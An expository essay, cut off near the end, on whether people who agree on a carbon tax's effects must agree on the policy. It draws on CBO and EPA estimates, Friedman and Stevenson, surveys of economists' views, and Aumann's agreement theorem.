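# Whether Rational People Who Agree on a Policy's Effects Can Agree on the Policy: The Case of Carbon Taxes

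## What a carbon tax does and what people can disagree about

A carbon tax is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. Governments usually collect it on coal, oil and gas, because a fuel's carbon content determines how much carbon dioxide it releases when burned. The main alternative is emissions trading, in which a government caps total emissions and lets firms buy and sell permits under the cap. The World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026) lists 87 carbon pricing policies, which cover just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. They raised more than $107 billion in 2025. Taxes brought in $27 billion of that, a fifth less than the year before, largely because Canada ended its federal fuel charge in April 2025, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS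 markets strengthen*.

The tax is also a good test case for a problem in epistemology and political philosophy. People often disagree about a policy because they have different beliefs about what it would do. If several rational people agreed on what a carbon tax would do to emissions, prices, each household and people not yet born, would they have to agree on whether to adopt it?

### How the tax works

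The economic case for the tax starts from external costs, which fall on people outside the transaction that causes them. A driver who buys a gallon of gasoline pays for the drilling, refining and delivery, but not for the harm the exhaust does to a farmer on another continent. The idea is not very controversial. Even the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Social Cost of Carbon*, which criticizes the usual way of measuring this harm, explains external costs in much the same terms.

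A carbon tax puts some of the missing cost into the price. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of proposed laws for the US Congress, worked through an example covering 2023 to 2032 in *Impose a Tax on Emissions of Greenhouse Gases*. In that example, a tax of $25 a tonne adds about $0.22 to a gallon of gasoline. In its first year, the tax gives people a reason to make any cut in emissions that costs less than $25 a tonne, but no reason to make a cut that costs more. A power company that could avoid a tonne for $15 by switching from coal to wind would save $10 by switching. A cement maker that would have to spend $80 to avoid the same tonne would pay the tax instead, and the government would not need to know either firm's costs.

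If the tax rose by 5% a year on top of inflation, CBO expected energy-related emissions in 2032 to be 11% lower than without it. Evidence from existing schemes suggests effects of roughly that size. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (Fernández Salguero, 2025) reports a meta-analysis of 21 pricing schemes that found cuts ranging from about 5% to 21%.

The tax also raises $865 billion over ten years in CBO's example, and $919 billion in the December 2024 update that Deloitte (2024) reported. A government can use the money to reduce its deficit, pay it back to people in equal amounts (a dividend), or spend it on something else. The United States has no federal carbon price, but several bills would create one, and they differ in how they would use the revenue. *Carbon Pricing Proposals in the 119th Congress* (Windorf and Ye, 2026) describes one bill that would send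 75% of the revenue to low- and middle-income households as rebates, and another that would put 75% into a trust fund mainly for infrastructure. How the revenue is used strongly affects which households gain overall, so two people arguing about "a carbon tax" may have different policies in mind.

### The social cost of carbon

How high should the tax be? Economists usually start from the social cost of carbon, the present money value of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculates it in four steps. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) first projects population, income and emissions, then uses a climate model to find how much extra warming an added quantity of carbon dioxide would cause, then turns that warming into money damages for each future year. Last, it marks those damages down to a present value with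 a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future costs count for less than present ones. With a constant discount rate *r*, and with D₁, D₂ and so on for the extra damage after one year, two years and so on, the sum is:

SCC = D₀ + D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + …

In EPA's own version, the discount rate changes over time. Its estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020 is $340 if the rate starts at 1.5%, $190 if it starts at 2% and $120 if it starts at 2.5%.

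If $190 is right, a tax at that level would bring about every cut that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no others. A $25 tax leaves undone all the cuts that cost between $25 and $190 a tonne, although each would prevent more harm than it costs. The $190 figure depends on physics and economics, but also on whose damage is counted and how much damage in the far future should matter. People can disagree about those last two choices even if they agree on all the facts about the climate.

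### What it means to share a model

A model of policy effects describes what could follow from a policy, including who gains and who loses, and how likely each outcome is. Let *a* be a policy and *x* be one complete way that things could turn out, including emissions, prices, the weather, and what happens to each person now and later. The model assigns a probability P(x | a) to every outcome under every policy. Two people share a model when they assign the same probability to each outcome under each policy they are choosing between, including doing nothing. The outcomes have to be detailed enough to contain everything that either person cares about, but they exclude value judgments, so the model can include a household's loss of $300 but not the claim that the household is treated unfairly.

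This is much stronger than agreeing on averages. Two people might both put the expected harm from a tonne at $190, but one is certain the harm will be $190 while the other expects a 1% chance of $19,000 and a 99% chance of none. A cautious person could reasonably want a higher tax in the second case. The example is exaggerated, but EPA did find distributions of harm with long upper tails, meaning small chances of very large damage. Averages also hide winners and losers. A tax with a dividend could leave the average household no better or worse off because nothing changed for anyone, or because half of all households gained $500 and the other half lost $500.

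People who share a model also agree on much more than climate science. Climate science links emissions to warming, and warming to sea levels, harvests and storms, but it does not predict how far drivers will cut back when gasoline costs 22 cents more, or whether a later government will keep paying the dividend. CBO points out that American cuts would have only a small effect on the climate if other large emitters did not cut as well. A person could therefore accept every finding about warming and still expect little from an American tax. The policy scholars Christopher Robert and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis* (2011) that the most important disagreements in climate policy are among people who already accept that human activity is very likely changing the climate, rather than between sceptics and believers.

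Nobody has a full model of this kind. CBO is unsure what emissions would be without the tax and how people would respond to it. Robert and Zeckhauser add that some possible futures have not occurred to anyone, so no model gives them a probability. The shared model is an idealisation, but it is useful because it removes one class of disagreement and lets us see what remains.

### Six things to disagree about

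Robert and Zeckhauser sort policy disagreements into six kinds. Three are factual disagreements about what a policy would cause, and they concern scope, model and estimate.

Analyses of a carbon tax can differ in scope, meaning which parts of the world they try to describe. The Tax Foundation's *Introduce a Carbon Tax at $25 per Ton* looks at how the tax would reduce wages, hours worked and output. CBO also considers that lower emissions might protect productivity by reducing damage from storms and heat. An analysis that leaves out this possible benefit will make the same tax look worse.

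People can disagree about the model, meaning here only the mechanisms through which the tax works rather than a full account of its effects. One person may think a taxed steelmaker will find cleaner ways to make steel, while another thinks production will move to a country without the tax, a shift economists call carbon leakage.

People who agree on the mechanism can still disagree about the estimate, meaning how large the effects are. *Effects of carbon pricing and other climate policies on CO2 emissions* (2024) cites an imprecise estimate that each $10 on the carbon price lowers the growth of emissions by 0.5%. Someone who trusts a larger figure will expect more from the tax. The number matters enough that CBO devoted a working paper, CBO (2021), to updating its own. Robert and Zeckhauser note that disputes over mechanism can often become disputes over estimates if both sides adopt a more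 general model. The argument about steel then becomes one about what share of production would move abroad, which data can help settle.

The other three kinds are value disagreements, which can survive when people expect the same effects. They concern standing, criteria and weights.

Standing is the question of whose losses count. Under an executive order President Trump issued in 2017, EPA tried for some years to count only climate damage inside the United States. Before and after that, it counted damage worldwide. Counting only domestic damage supports a much lower tax, but no discovery about the climate prompted the change.

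People can disagree about which criteria to use when judging a climate policy. Windorf and Ye describe a bill that would charge fossil fuel companies $1 trillion for emissions from fuels they extracted or refined between 2000 and 2023. Those emissions have already happened, so the charge gives nobody a reason to emit less. Someone who judges climate policy only by the emissions it prevents will therefore prefer an ordinary carbon tax, while someone who also cares whether the companies that profited from past emissions pay for the damage may prefer the charge.

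Weights are how much each person and each criterion counts. Suppose a carbon tax costs a poor household $100 and leaves a rich one $120 better off. Adding up the dollars gives a gain of $20, but someone who counts each of the poor household's dollars twice gets a loss of $80. Robert and Zeckhauser argue that economists cannot settle the matter by measuring well-being, because they have no way to compare one person's well-being with another's. The discount rate raises a similar problem between people who live at different times.

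### Where facts and values run together

These kinds sometimes overlap, and Robert and Zeckhauser find scope especially hard to separate from values. EPA's social cost of carbon leaves out ocean acidification and most of the damage from extreme weather, which the agency says implicitly values that damage at zero. One analyst might leave out acidification because nobody has good data on what it costs. Another might publish the same number because she thinks harm to sea life matters only when it harms people. We could tell them apart by asking what each would include if all the damage could be measured. The first analyst would add acidification, and the second would add only its effects on people.

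Gaps in the evidence can also make a disagreement about facts look like one about values. When nobody knows whether a government would keep its promise to pay a dividend, people tend to rely on their general outlook on government. Robert and Zeckhauser call this a provisional values disagreement. A shared model would end it, since the model already includes the probability that the government keeps its word. They suspect that "respect for nature" often works similarly, as a rule of thumb for avoiding damage that nobody has measured. That may be true of some people, but better forecasts would not change the mind of someone who thinks a forest is worth keeping even if it benefits nobody.

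Self-interest fits the scheme less well. Robert and Zeckhauser treat it as one more source of a person's values, but a coal miner who opposes the tax because he would lose his job may agree with its supporters about whose interests count and how much. He may also think the country as a whole would be better off with the tax. His interests conflict with those of the people who gain, and calling this a value disagreement hides the difference between what someone wants and what they judge to be best overall.

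### Three kinds of common conclusion

"Agreeing on the policy" is ambiguous too. The most demanding version is that people rank all the available policies in the same order. CBO compared three versions of the tax, all starting at $25 a tonne:

| Version | Deficit reduction, 2023–2032 | Energy-related emissions in 2032, compared with no tax |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 5% a year plus inflation | $865 billion | 11% lower |
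| Rises 2% a year plus inflation | $769 billion | 9% lower |
| Rises 2% a year plus inflation, gasoline exempt | $571 billion | 8% lower |

Someone who cares only about the deficit and someone who cares only about emissions would rank these versions identically, with no tax in last place, but this is partly luck. A fourth version that rises at 5% but pays out all its revenue as a dividend would cut emissions by about as much as the first, so the climate advocate would like it almost as much. The deficit hawk would consider it no better than having no tax.

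Both of them still support the first version, but for different reasons, so they agree only in a weaker sense. Such coalitions exist. The Niskanen Center's *A Carbon Tax Would Help Reduce the Federal Deficit* recommends the tax both to raise revenue and to encourage clean energy, and lists the Business Roundtable and the American Petroleum Institute among the tax's supporters. But the agreement lasts only while the first version is available. If Congress ruled it out, the climate advocate would turn to the dividend and the deficit hawk to the slower tax.

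People can also accept the same compromise when it is nobody's first choice. The MARKET CHOICE Act, which a Republican and a Democrat reintroduced in the House of Representatives in May 2025, is an example. According to Windorf and Ye, the bill combines a tax of $40 a tonne with the repeal of federal fuel excise taxes. It would also stop EPA from adding greenhouse gas rules for most of the taxed emissions until 2038, unless emissions overshoot set targets. A legislator who wants both the tax and the rules could vote for it, and so could one who would rather have neither but dislikes the rules more. Neither has to change their mind, but each must believe that the bill is better than what would happen without it. If they share a model, they will at least agree on what would happen without it.

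## The argument that agreement on facts should bring agreement on policy

If two voters share a model of a carbon tax's effects but vote on opposite sides, the conclusion that one of them must be stubborn or must have reasoned badly depends on several premises. One of these premises is much easier to doubt than the others.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Each person ranks policies only by their effects.
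2. They assign the same probabilities to those effects.
3. They value the effects alike, or nearly enough.
4. So they rank the policies alike.

The conclusion does follow. Let v(x) be the value a person puts on an outcome x. Someone who judges a policy *a* by its effects can score it by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

V(a) = Σ P(x | a) · v(x)

Two people with the same probabilities and the same values will calculate the same score for each policy, so they will rank the policies in the same order. They can also measure value on different scales. If Ben's value for each outcome is twice Anna's plus five, his score for each policy will also be twice hers plus five, and their rankings will still match.

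We can also make "nearly enough" precise. Suppose Anna and Ben use a common scale, and their values for any outcome differ by at most ε. A score is a weighted average of values, so their scores for any policy also differ by at most ε. If Anna prefers one policy to another by more than 2ε, Ben must prefer it too. For example, let ε be $50 per household. If Anna thinks a carbon tax beats no tax by $300 per household, Ben must think it does so by at least $200. But if she thinks a $60 tax beats a $50 tax by only $20 per household, he may prefer the $50 tax, because her margin is less than $100.

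The argument depends mostly on the premise that people value the effects alike. This premise covers standing, criteria, weights and attitudes to risk. Once people share the same model, nearly everything they could still disagree about is in v, and the argument assumes they agree on it.

Suppose a carbon tax costs each household $100 and does nothing for the climate unless other countries adopt their own. Anna would pay $300 for the benefits of joint action, many of which go to people abroad. Ben would pay $125. If both put the chance that other countries follow at 60%, Anna expects a net gain of $80 (0.6 × 300 − 100) and Ben a net loss of $25 (0.6 × 125 − 100). Anna therefore votes for the tax and Ben votes against it, even though they agree on its effects.

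Anna and Ben would not disagree at every probability, though. Anna supports the tax if the chance is above one in three, and Ben supports it if the chance is above 80%. If they both thought the chance was 20%, they would both oppose the tax, and at 90% they would both support it. So people with different values can still agree on a policy if the probability is high or low enough. Better information can also start a disagreement. If Anna and Ben both believed the chance was 20% and then learned that it was 60%, Anna would switch to supporting the tax while Ben would still oppose it.

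The other two premises can also be doubted. Some people think a policy can be wrong even if it has the best effects. And rational people may not arrive at the same probabilities, although the agreement theorem gives conditions under which they must. But even someone who accepts both premises needs a reason to believe that people value the effects in the same way.

### Friedman's claim about real disputes

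The argument shows what would follow if people agreed on both the probabilities and the values, but not which of the two they usually disagree about. The best-known answer is in the economist Milton Friedman's essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966), first published in 1953. Friedman accepted that two people can expect the same consequences from a law and still disagree about whether to pass it. But he judged that most disagreements over economic policy came from different predictions, which progress in economics could in principle remove, and not mainly from differences in basic values, "differences about which men can ultimately only fight."

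Friedman limited the claim to "disinterested citizens" in the Western world of his day, especially the United States. It therefore does not cover a coal miner who opposes a carbon tax to keep his job. The claim was also limited to agreement about economic consequences, and he noted that people who agreed on those could still disagree about a law's political or social consequences. The shared model in the carbon tax case includes political and social consequences too, so people who share it agree on more than Friedman had in mind. He said that the claim was itself a factual one, to be accepted or rejected on the evidence.

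Friedman's main example was the minimum wage. He thought supporters and opponents both wanted everyone to earn a living wage. Supporters predicted that a minimum wage would raise the pay of the lowest-paid workers without putting many people out of work, while opponents predicted that the harm from lost jobs would outweigh the benefit of higher pay. He thought the same was true of arguments about trade unions, price controls and tariffs. He even thought that different predictions about economies of scale explained much of the dispute between socialism and private enterprise.

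The example supports his argument less than it seems to. Suppose everyone agrees that a higher minimum wage would give 95 workers an extra $2,000 a year and put five others out of work. Two people who both want a living wage for all could still disagree about whether that is worth it, because they also need to agree on how to weigh the workers who gain against those who lose their jobs. A carbon tax raises the same problem. Almost everyone wants both a stable climate and cheap energy, and the tax makes energy more expensive to make the climate more stable.

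### Belief, attitude and interest

In *The Nature of Ethical Disagreement* (1948), the philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief, where two people can't both be right about the facts, from disagreement in attitude, where one is for something and the other against it. His example was a union asking for higher wages from a company that refuses. The two sides disagree in attitude, and they may also disagree in belief, perhaps about how much the cost of living has risen or how much the company can afford. Stevenson argued that evidence about the cost of living will settle the dispute only if the attitudes rest on beliefs that the evidence would change.

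Opponents of a carbon tax differ in this way. A voter who opposes it because she expects the government to stop paying the dividend after two years might change her mind if she saw good evidence that the dividend would last. Ben, at 60%, would not change his mind, because he has no false belief to correct. The coal miner opposes the tax because he believes it will close his mine. That belief may be true, and if it is, better evidence would make him more opposed.

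Stevenson thought two people could share all their beliefs, make no errors of reasoning and still have opposed attitudes because they differ in temperament, upbringing or social position. Friedman could have agreed, since his claim was about how often this happens.

In *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, a 2018 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander named two common views of political disagreement, building on a distinction made by one of his commenters. Mistake theorists think of politics as something like medicine. The state is the patient, everyone wants it to recover, and the doctors disagree about the treatment. Conflict theorists think of politics as a war between groups with opposed interests, in which debate plays a minor part. Alexander used the carbon tax to illustrate the mistake theorists' complaint about democracy, which is that ordinary people do things like vote against carbon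 taxes because they don't believe in global warming.

A mistake theorist thinks that people's probabilities differ, but that their values are close enough for them to agree on policy if they agreed on the probabilities. A conflict theorist thinks that with a shared model, each side would only understand more exactly what it was fighting for.

Alexander also divided each group into an easy and a hard version. Easy mistake theorists blame simple errors by foolish people, while hard ones think the questions are difficult and the evidence is thin. A voter who denies global warming fits the easy version. Disputes over whether steel production would move abroad, or whether a later Congress would keep the dividend, fit the hard version much better. Easy conflict theorists blame wicked people, while hard ones blame a clash between understandable worldviews, such as wanting to spread modern industry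 to end poverty and wanting to preserve traditional cultures. Such a clash is a disagreement about values and need not involve anyone's self-interest, so "conflict theory" covers two different reasons people with the same model might oppose each other, self-interest and values.

Neither theory plausibly explains all politics. In *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake*, on Slate Star Codex, Alexander said he had caricatured both, and that everyone combines them in some proportion. He leaned toward mistake theory in 2018 and later made a fuller case against conflict theory. But the proportion may vary between disputes, and we need evidence to determine it.

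### Economists as a test

Economists are a good group for testing Friedman's claim. They know the research, they can put numbers on their predictions, and most have little money at stake in the policies they study. If most disagreement about policy comes from different predictions, economists with similar predictions should mostly favor similar policies.

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) ran this test in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*. In the summer of 1996 they sent questionnaires to specialists at the universities with the 40 leading economics departments in the United States. Replies came from 65 labor economists (39% of those asked) and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending (66%). The labor economists judged six policy proposals and the public economists seven, by marking a line from "strongly oppose" (0) to "strongly favor" (100).

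The economists also gave their best estimates of facts relevant to the proposals, such as how many teenagers would lose their jobs if the minimum wage rose by 10%. Then they answered four questions about values. Two asked whether the federal government should redistribute more or less income, one of them assuming that redistribution did not harm the economy. The other two asked how much weight policy should give to equity versus efficiency, and to individual versus social responsibility. Fuchs and colleagues combined the four answers into a single score that ran from right to left.

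Economists disagreed so widely that their answers on a typical proposal were about as spread out as if they had fallen evenly along the whole scale. At least three quarters of the respondents took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a rise of 25 cents a gallon in the federal gasoline tax, which is also the proposal most like a carbon tax. The median economist rated it 84 out of 100.

To find out what lay behind the disagreement, Fuchs and colleagues fitted an equation for each proposal:

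support = b₀ + b₁ × (values score) + b₂ × (factual estimates) + error

They fitted the model once with both the values and the estimates, once with only the estimates, and once with only the values. The table shows the share of the variation in support that each version explained for seven of the proposals.

| Proposal | Estimates only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the gasoline tax | 0.5% | 21% | 23% |
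| Raise the minimum wage | 2.5% | 51% | 51% |
| Raise welfare payments (labor economists) | 4% | 47% | 51% |
| End a federal affirmative action program | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| Expand tax-favored retirement accounts | 18% | 19% | 31% |
| Rely more on states to fund schools | 24% | 11% | 27% |
| Replace part of the payroll tax with mandatory saving | 9% | 2% | 10% |

Values predicted policy opinions better than estimates did on most proposals, often by a lot. After controlling for the estimates, the values score still had a statistically significant effect on opinions of all six labor proposals and four of the seven public economics proposals. The estimates, taken together, were significant for only four of the 13. Simple correlations showed the same pattern. Among labor economists, policy opinions had a typical correlation of 0.53 with values and 0.18 with estimates. Among public economists,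 the figures were 0.35 and 0.13.

The minimum wage result is a particular problem for Friedman's argument because the minimum wage was his own example. The labor economists disagreed about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but those who expected larger losses were not significantly more opposed to it. *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba 1997), an earlier version of the study, reported a significant link after one extreme answer was dropped, but the link was no longer significant once the equation included values. Another survey from the time, by Robert Whaples, found that labor economists who expected larger job losses were less supportive of a higher minimum wage, but Whaples did not take values into account.

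The 1997 version also tested whether economists were simply following their party. Party predicted many of their opinions on its own, but it added little once the equation also included their values.

In Overcoming Bias' *On Policy, Fact Experts Ignore Facts*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that values seemed to determine most policy opinions "almost entirely", and that this made him ashamed to be human. He also pointed to Fuchs's 1996 survey of 50 leading health economists, who agreed much more about what determines health and health spending than about health policy. Their few disagreements about the facts did not explain their disagreements about policy. This survey is arguably better evidence against Friedman than the labor and public surveys, because the health economists came closer to sharing a model and still disagreed about policy.

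"Almost entirely" is too strong, however, because estimates mattered a good deal for affirmative action, retirement accounts and school funding. Values and estimates together also left most of the variation unexplained, accounting on average for 38% of it among labor economists and 27% among public economists.

### Doubts about the survey

With only 65 or 69 people in each group, the survey could easily miss a modest effect. A correlation in a group of that size has to be about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so an estimate with no significant effect may still have influenced economists' policy views. But small samples don't explain why values predicted those views so much better than estimates did, since the same people answered both sets of questions.

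The estimates were also noisy. Economists may have read the same question in different ways, and such random differences pull correlations toward zero. Fuchs and colleagues checked the size of this effect for one question, about how much men's work responds to their wages, which economists can measure in at least four ways. Differences between the four measures would account for less than a fifth of the spread in the answers. That much noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.20 to 0.18. Noise would have to make up almost nine tenths of the spread to reduce a true correlation of 0.53 to 0.18.

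A more serious problem is that the survey may have covered the wrong facts. For the gasoline tax, the only estimate in the equation was the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much less gasoline people buy when the price goes up. At the median answer of −0.4, a 10% higher price cuts purchases by 4%. The survey left out how much harm a gallon of gasoline does, which is surely one of the main things an economist would want to know before taxing gasoline.

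Even the elasticity could have mattered more than the equation shows. An economist who wants the tax to raise revenue will like it better if drivers hardly respond, while one who wants it to reduce pollution will like it better if they respond a lot. Both might rely heavily on the estimate, but it would move their support in opposite directions, so it could seem to have no effect in the group as a whole. Fuchs and colleagues noticed that the estimate could work either way, but their equation assumes that a given estimate moves everyone's support in the same direction. Similarly, a forecast that emissions will barely fall under a carbon tax disappoints a climate advocate but reassures a finance minister who is counting on the revenue.

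It is also unclear whether the values questions measured values. One asked whether the federal government should do more or less to redistribute income, which is close to asking about policy. We would expect people who want more redistribution to want higher welfare payments too. Answers to this question also depend on beliefs about facts. When the question stipulated that redistribution would have no economic cost, average support rose by about 16 points among public economists and 12 among labor economists. The increase reflects both how much economists thought redistribution would cost and how much they minded the cost. Fuchs and colleagues replied that answers to the values questions correlated with each other much more closely than opinions on different policies did, which we wouldn't expect if "values" were only a summary of policy opinions. But they granted that beliefs about crime,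 family stability or political harmony might explain a person's views on redistribution.

The economist Bryan Caplan suggested to Hanson that learning facts may also change what people value, so an opinion that seems to come from values could ultimately come from facts. Hanson called this a slim hope. *Positive vs. Normative Economics* offers some indirect support for it. The paper used two national surveys and found that much the same things predict people's factual and normative beliefs about economics. Education was the strongest predictor of both, and more educated people's beliefs of both kinds were closer to those of people trained in economics. But educated people differ from others in many ways besides the facts they know, so this doesn't show that the facts changed their values. And if learning economics brought values together, we would expect economics professors to be close to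 one another, but the professors in the 1996 surveys were still far apart.

A small experiment within the labor survey also supports this. Half of the questionnaires, chosen at random, put the factual questions before the policy questions. If economists had not been thinking about the facts, answering the factual questions first should have changed their policy opinions. The order significantly changed only their views on welfare payments, which they supported less after giving their estimates.

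Together these doubts weaken the conclusion that facts hardly matter. But the survey gives very little support to Friedman's claim that different predictions account for most disagreement among disinterested people.

### A tax without an agreed price

Later surveys seem to show that economists agree much more. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, studied a panel of about 40 leading economists who had answered 80 questions for the University of Chicago's business school by October 2012. Only 6% of the answers went against the majority view, and the panel showed no sign of splitting into liberal and conservative camps. Economists were much less likely to dissent or say they were uncertain on questions with a large body of research. This last result suggests that evidence does bring predictions together, as Friedman expected.

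The 6% figure, though, doesn't count "uncertain" answers as dissent. Counting every answer that differed from the most common one gives 30%. The two questions that Gordon and Dahl quote are also both predictions, one about whether the Federal Reserve's policies would raise growth and one about whether fracking would increase exports. Agreement on predictions doesn't imply agreement on what to do. Fuchs and colleagues cite a 1992 survey of 464 economists that found considerable consensus overall, but very high disagreement on the seven questions about what the government should do.

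Surveys of environmental economists have covered energy taxes, which are closer to the carbon tax. Kosnik, Whitehead and Haab (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, analyzed 192 replies to a 2023 survey of the economists' main American association, and 83% of respondents agreed that the United States should increase energy taxes. But 77% called themselves liberal and fewer than 4% leaned conservative, so they may agree as much because they have similar values as because they know the same facts. Support was already 84% in a similar 2012 survey, though, when only 60% of respondents were liberal, which counts against that explanation. Response rates were low, at 36% in 2012 and 16% in 2023 (counting only usable replies), and the people who didn't reply may have answered differently.

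Agreement on taxes seems weaker outside the United States. *Do Environmental and Natural Resource Economists Around the World Agree?* (University of Nebraska–Lincoln, 2026) describes the newest survey, which has 193 early responses from Europe, Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. About 73% agreed that emissions taxes or tradable permits control pollution more efficiently than fixed standards, and nearly 82% were concerned about climate change. But answers to questions about energy taxes and the use of tax revenue were often mixed or neutral. The economists who ran the survey suggest that taxes depend more on local institutions, so a good tax in one country might be a bad one in another. If so, some respondents may have been judging different policies.

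The claim that pricing is efficient is also narrow. It means only that pricing achieves a given cut in emissions at a lower total cost. Someone can accept that and still oppose a carbon tax because she wants a smaller cut or dislikes who would pay for it. In the American survey, agreement was weaker on more specific questions. Only 55.5% wanted to return the revenue from emissions taxes or permits to the public through dividends or lower income taxes. When Kosnik and colleagues asked about using the revenue to reduce the national debt, the most common answer was neutral.

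What about the level of the tax? Drupp, Nesje and Schmidt (2022), in *Pricing Carbon*, asked experts who had published on carbon pricing what price they would recommend to a hypothetical world government. They received 445 responses from almost 40 countries:

| Year | Median price per tonne | Mean price per tonne | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $40 | $50 | $25 to $50 |
| 2030 | $70 | $92 | $50 to $100 |
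| 2050 | $100 | $224 | $75 to $250 |

Nearly all the experts wanted a carbon price above the global average, which was below $3 a tonne at the time by one estimate. Fewer than 2% recommended $3 or less. They differed much more about how high the price should go, especially for later years. For 2050, the 75th percentile of their recommendations was more than three times the 25th.

The experts were more flexible than these figures suggest. Drupp and colleagues also asked each expert what range of prices they would be comfortable recommending. More than half could accept $40 in 2020, and more than half could accept $50 or $60 in 2030. No price for 2050 was acceptable to a majority, although 48% could accept $100.

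We should expect roughly this pattern if the experts' values are similar but not identical. Moderate differences in values don't change the choice between $3 and $40, which is clear for most of them, but can matter in the choice between $75 and $250, which is closer for many. However, different predictions would produce the same pattern, and these experts did not share a model. Drupp and colleagues deliberately let each expert rely on their own understanding of the climate and the economy, and one respondent described the answers as "grounded at least as much in fact-based intuition as in formal modeling."

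In the survey, experts who would spend some of the revenue on transfers to other countries tended to recommend higher prices, and those who would use it for tax cuts or payments to firms tended to recommend lower ones. So part of the disagreement about the price may be about who should get the money. But much of the variation remained unexplained even after accounting for the experts' views on climate risks, the cost of cutting emissions and discounting. When an expert recommends a low price, we often can't tell whether she expects less damage from warming or cares less about the damage she expects.

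## Whether rational people must come to share a model

So far, we have assumed that Anna and Ben share a model. Real people read different studies and trust different sources, so they start with different beliefs about what a carbon tax would do. A well-known theorem gives conditions under which being rational would be enough to bring those beliefs together.

### The agreement theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

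A prior is the probability someone gives an event before seeing any private evidence, and a posterior is their probability after updating on that evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. It is enough for Anna's and Ben's posteriors to be common knowledge, even if they never show each other their evidence.

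The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004) explain the proof in *Are Disagreements Honest?* Suppose it is common knowledge that Anna's probability is *p* and Ben's is *q*. Take the set of all situations in which this is common knowledge. Anna's evidence varies across these situations, but her probability is *p* in all of them. So if she knew only that the true situation was in the set, her probability would still be *p*, because the average of many *p*'s is *p*. By the same reasoning, Ben's would be *q*. They would then have the same prior and the same information, so *p* must equal *q*.

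### A worked conversation

Suppose Anna and Ben each start out 50% confident that a carbon tax would cut emissions by at least 10%, and then read separate studies. Each study has a 75% chance of a favorable result if the tax would achieve the cut, and a 25% chance if it would not. A favorable result therefore triples the odds, and an unfavorable one divides them by three.

Anna has read two studies, both favorable, so her odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. Ben has read one unfavorable study, so his odds are 1 to 3, or 25%. Each knows how many studies the other has read, but not the results. They then take turns announcing their probabilities:

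1. Anna says 90%. Mixed results would have left her at 50% and two unfavorable ones at 10%, so Ben can tell that both of her studies were favorable. He multiplies his odds by nine, which makes them 3 to 1.
2. Ben says 75%. If his study had been favorable, he would have said 96%, so Anna can tell that it was unfavorable. She divides her odds by three, which also makes them 3 to 1.
3. Anna says 75%, and they agree.

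They end up with the probability they would have reached by reading all three studies. Averaging their original probabilities would have given 57.5%, but Anna's opinion counted for more because she had more evidence.

Agreement doesn't always combine the evidence this well. Suppose the tax will work if two state regulators adopt the same rules and fail otherwise, and each regulator is equally likely to choose either of two sets. Anna knows what the first regulator will choose, and Ben knows what the second will choose. Both put the tax's chance of working at 50%, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other, although between them they know the answer. Two rational people could therefore share a model and still be badly wrong about the tax. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) cites recent work on when agreement matches what people would believe if they shared all their information.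 *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as open the related question of when the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

### How long agreement takes

In 1982, the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that if the number of possible situations is finite, people with a common prior who keep announcing their probabilities will agree after a finite number of messages, but that number can be enormous. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson began with the conjecture that honest, rational people disagree because the conversation would take too long.

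He found that it wouldn't. Suppose we want two people's probabilities to be within ε of each other, with a chance of at least 1 − δ. Then they need at most

1/(δε²)

messages, however much each of them knows. One of Aaronson's examples is the probability that unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimeters by 2100. To have at least a 75% chance of coming within 25 percentage points of each other on this question, two people would need at most 64 messages. Aaronson remarks that the world would be very different if any two people could get that close in an hour.

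The bound holds because each message that exposes a large disagreement also moves someone's probability by a large step. The steps average out to zero, and a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. A random walk with steps of size ε reaches one of those limits after about 1/ε² steps.

A carbon tax has many effects, and people who agree about its effect on emissions may still disagree about its effect on prices. But *Tractable Agreement Protocols* also bounds the number of rounds needed to reach agreement when people have beliefs about many quantities at once, and this bound does not depend on the number of quantities.

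The calculations between messages are a bigger obstacle. Aaronson describes a way for people with limited computing power to imitate perfectly rational ones, but the time it takes grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is 262,144 in the sea-level example. Aaronson concedes that the procedure isn't practical.

Hanson added that, in such a conversation, Anna should expect Ben's next estimate to be, on average, neither higher nor lower than the one she has just announced. When she says 90%, for example, she thinks there is a 70% chance that his study was favorable, in which case he will say 96%, and a 30% chance that it was unfavorable, in which case he will say 75%. The weighted average of his possible answers is 90%, which matches her own estimate.

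In political arguments, by contrast, people can predict each other's disagreement. Someone who tells an opponent of the carbon tax that it would almost certainly cut emissions can be confident that the opponent will give a lower probability. Cowen and Hanson argue that when people can do this, someone is failing to use the information in the other's opinion.

### Must rational people have the same prior?

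Cowen and Hanson describe research that weakens most of Aumann's assumptions, but not the common prior, and still reaches roughly the same conclusion. If Anna had started at 60% and Ben at 30%, they could have shared all their evidence, updated on it correctly and still disagreed.

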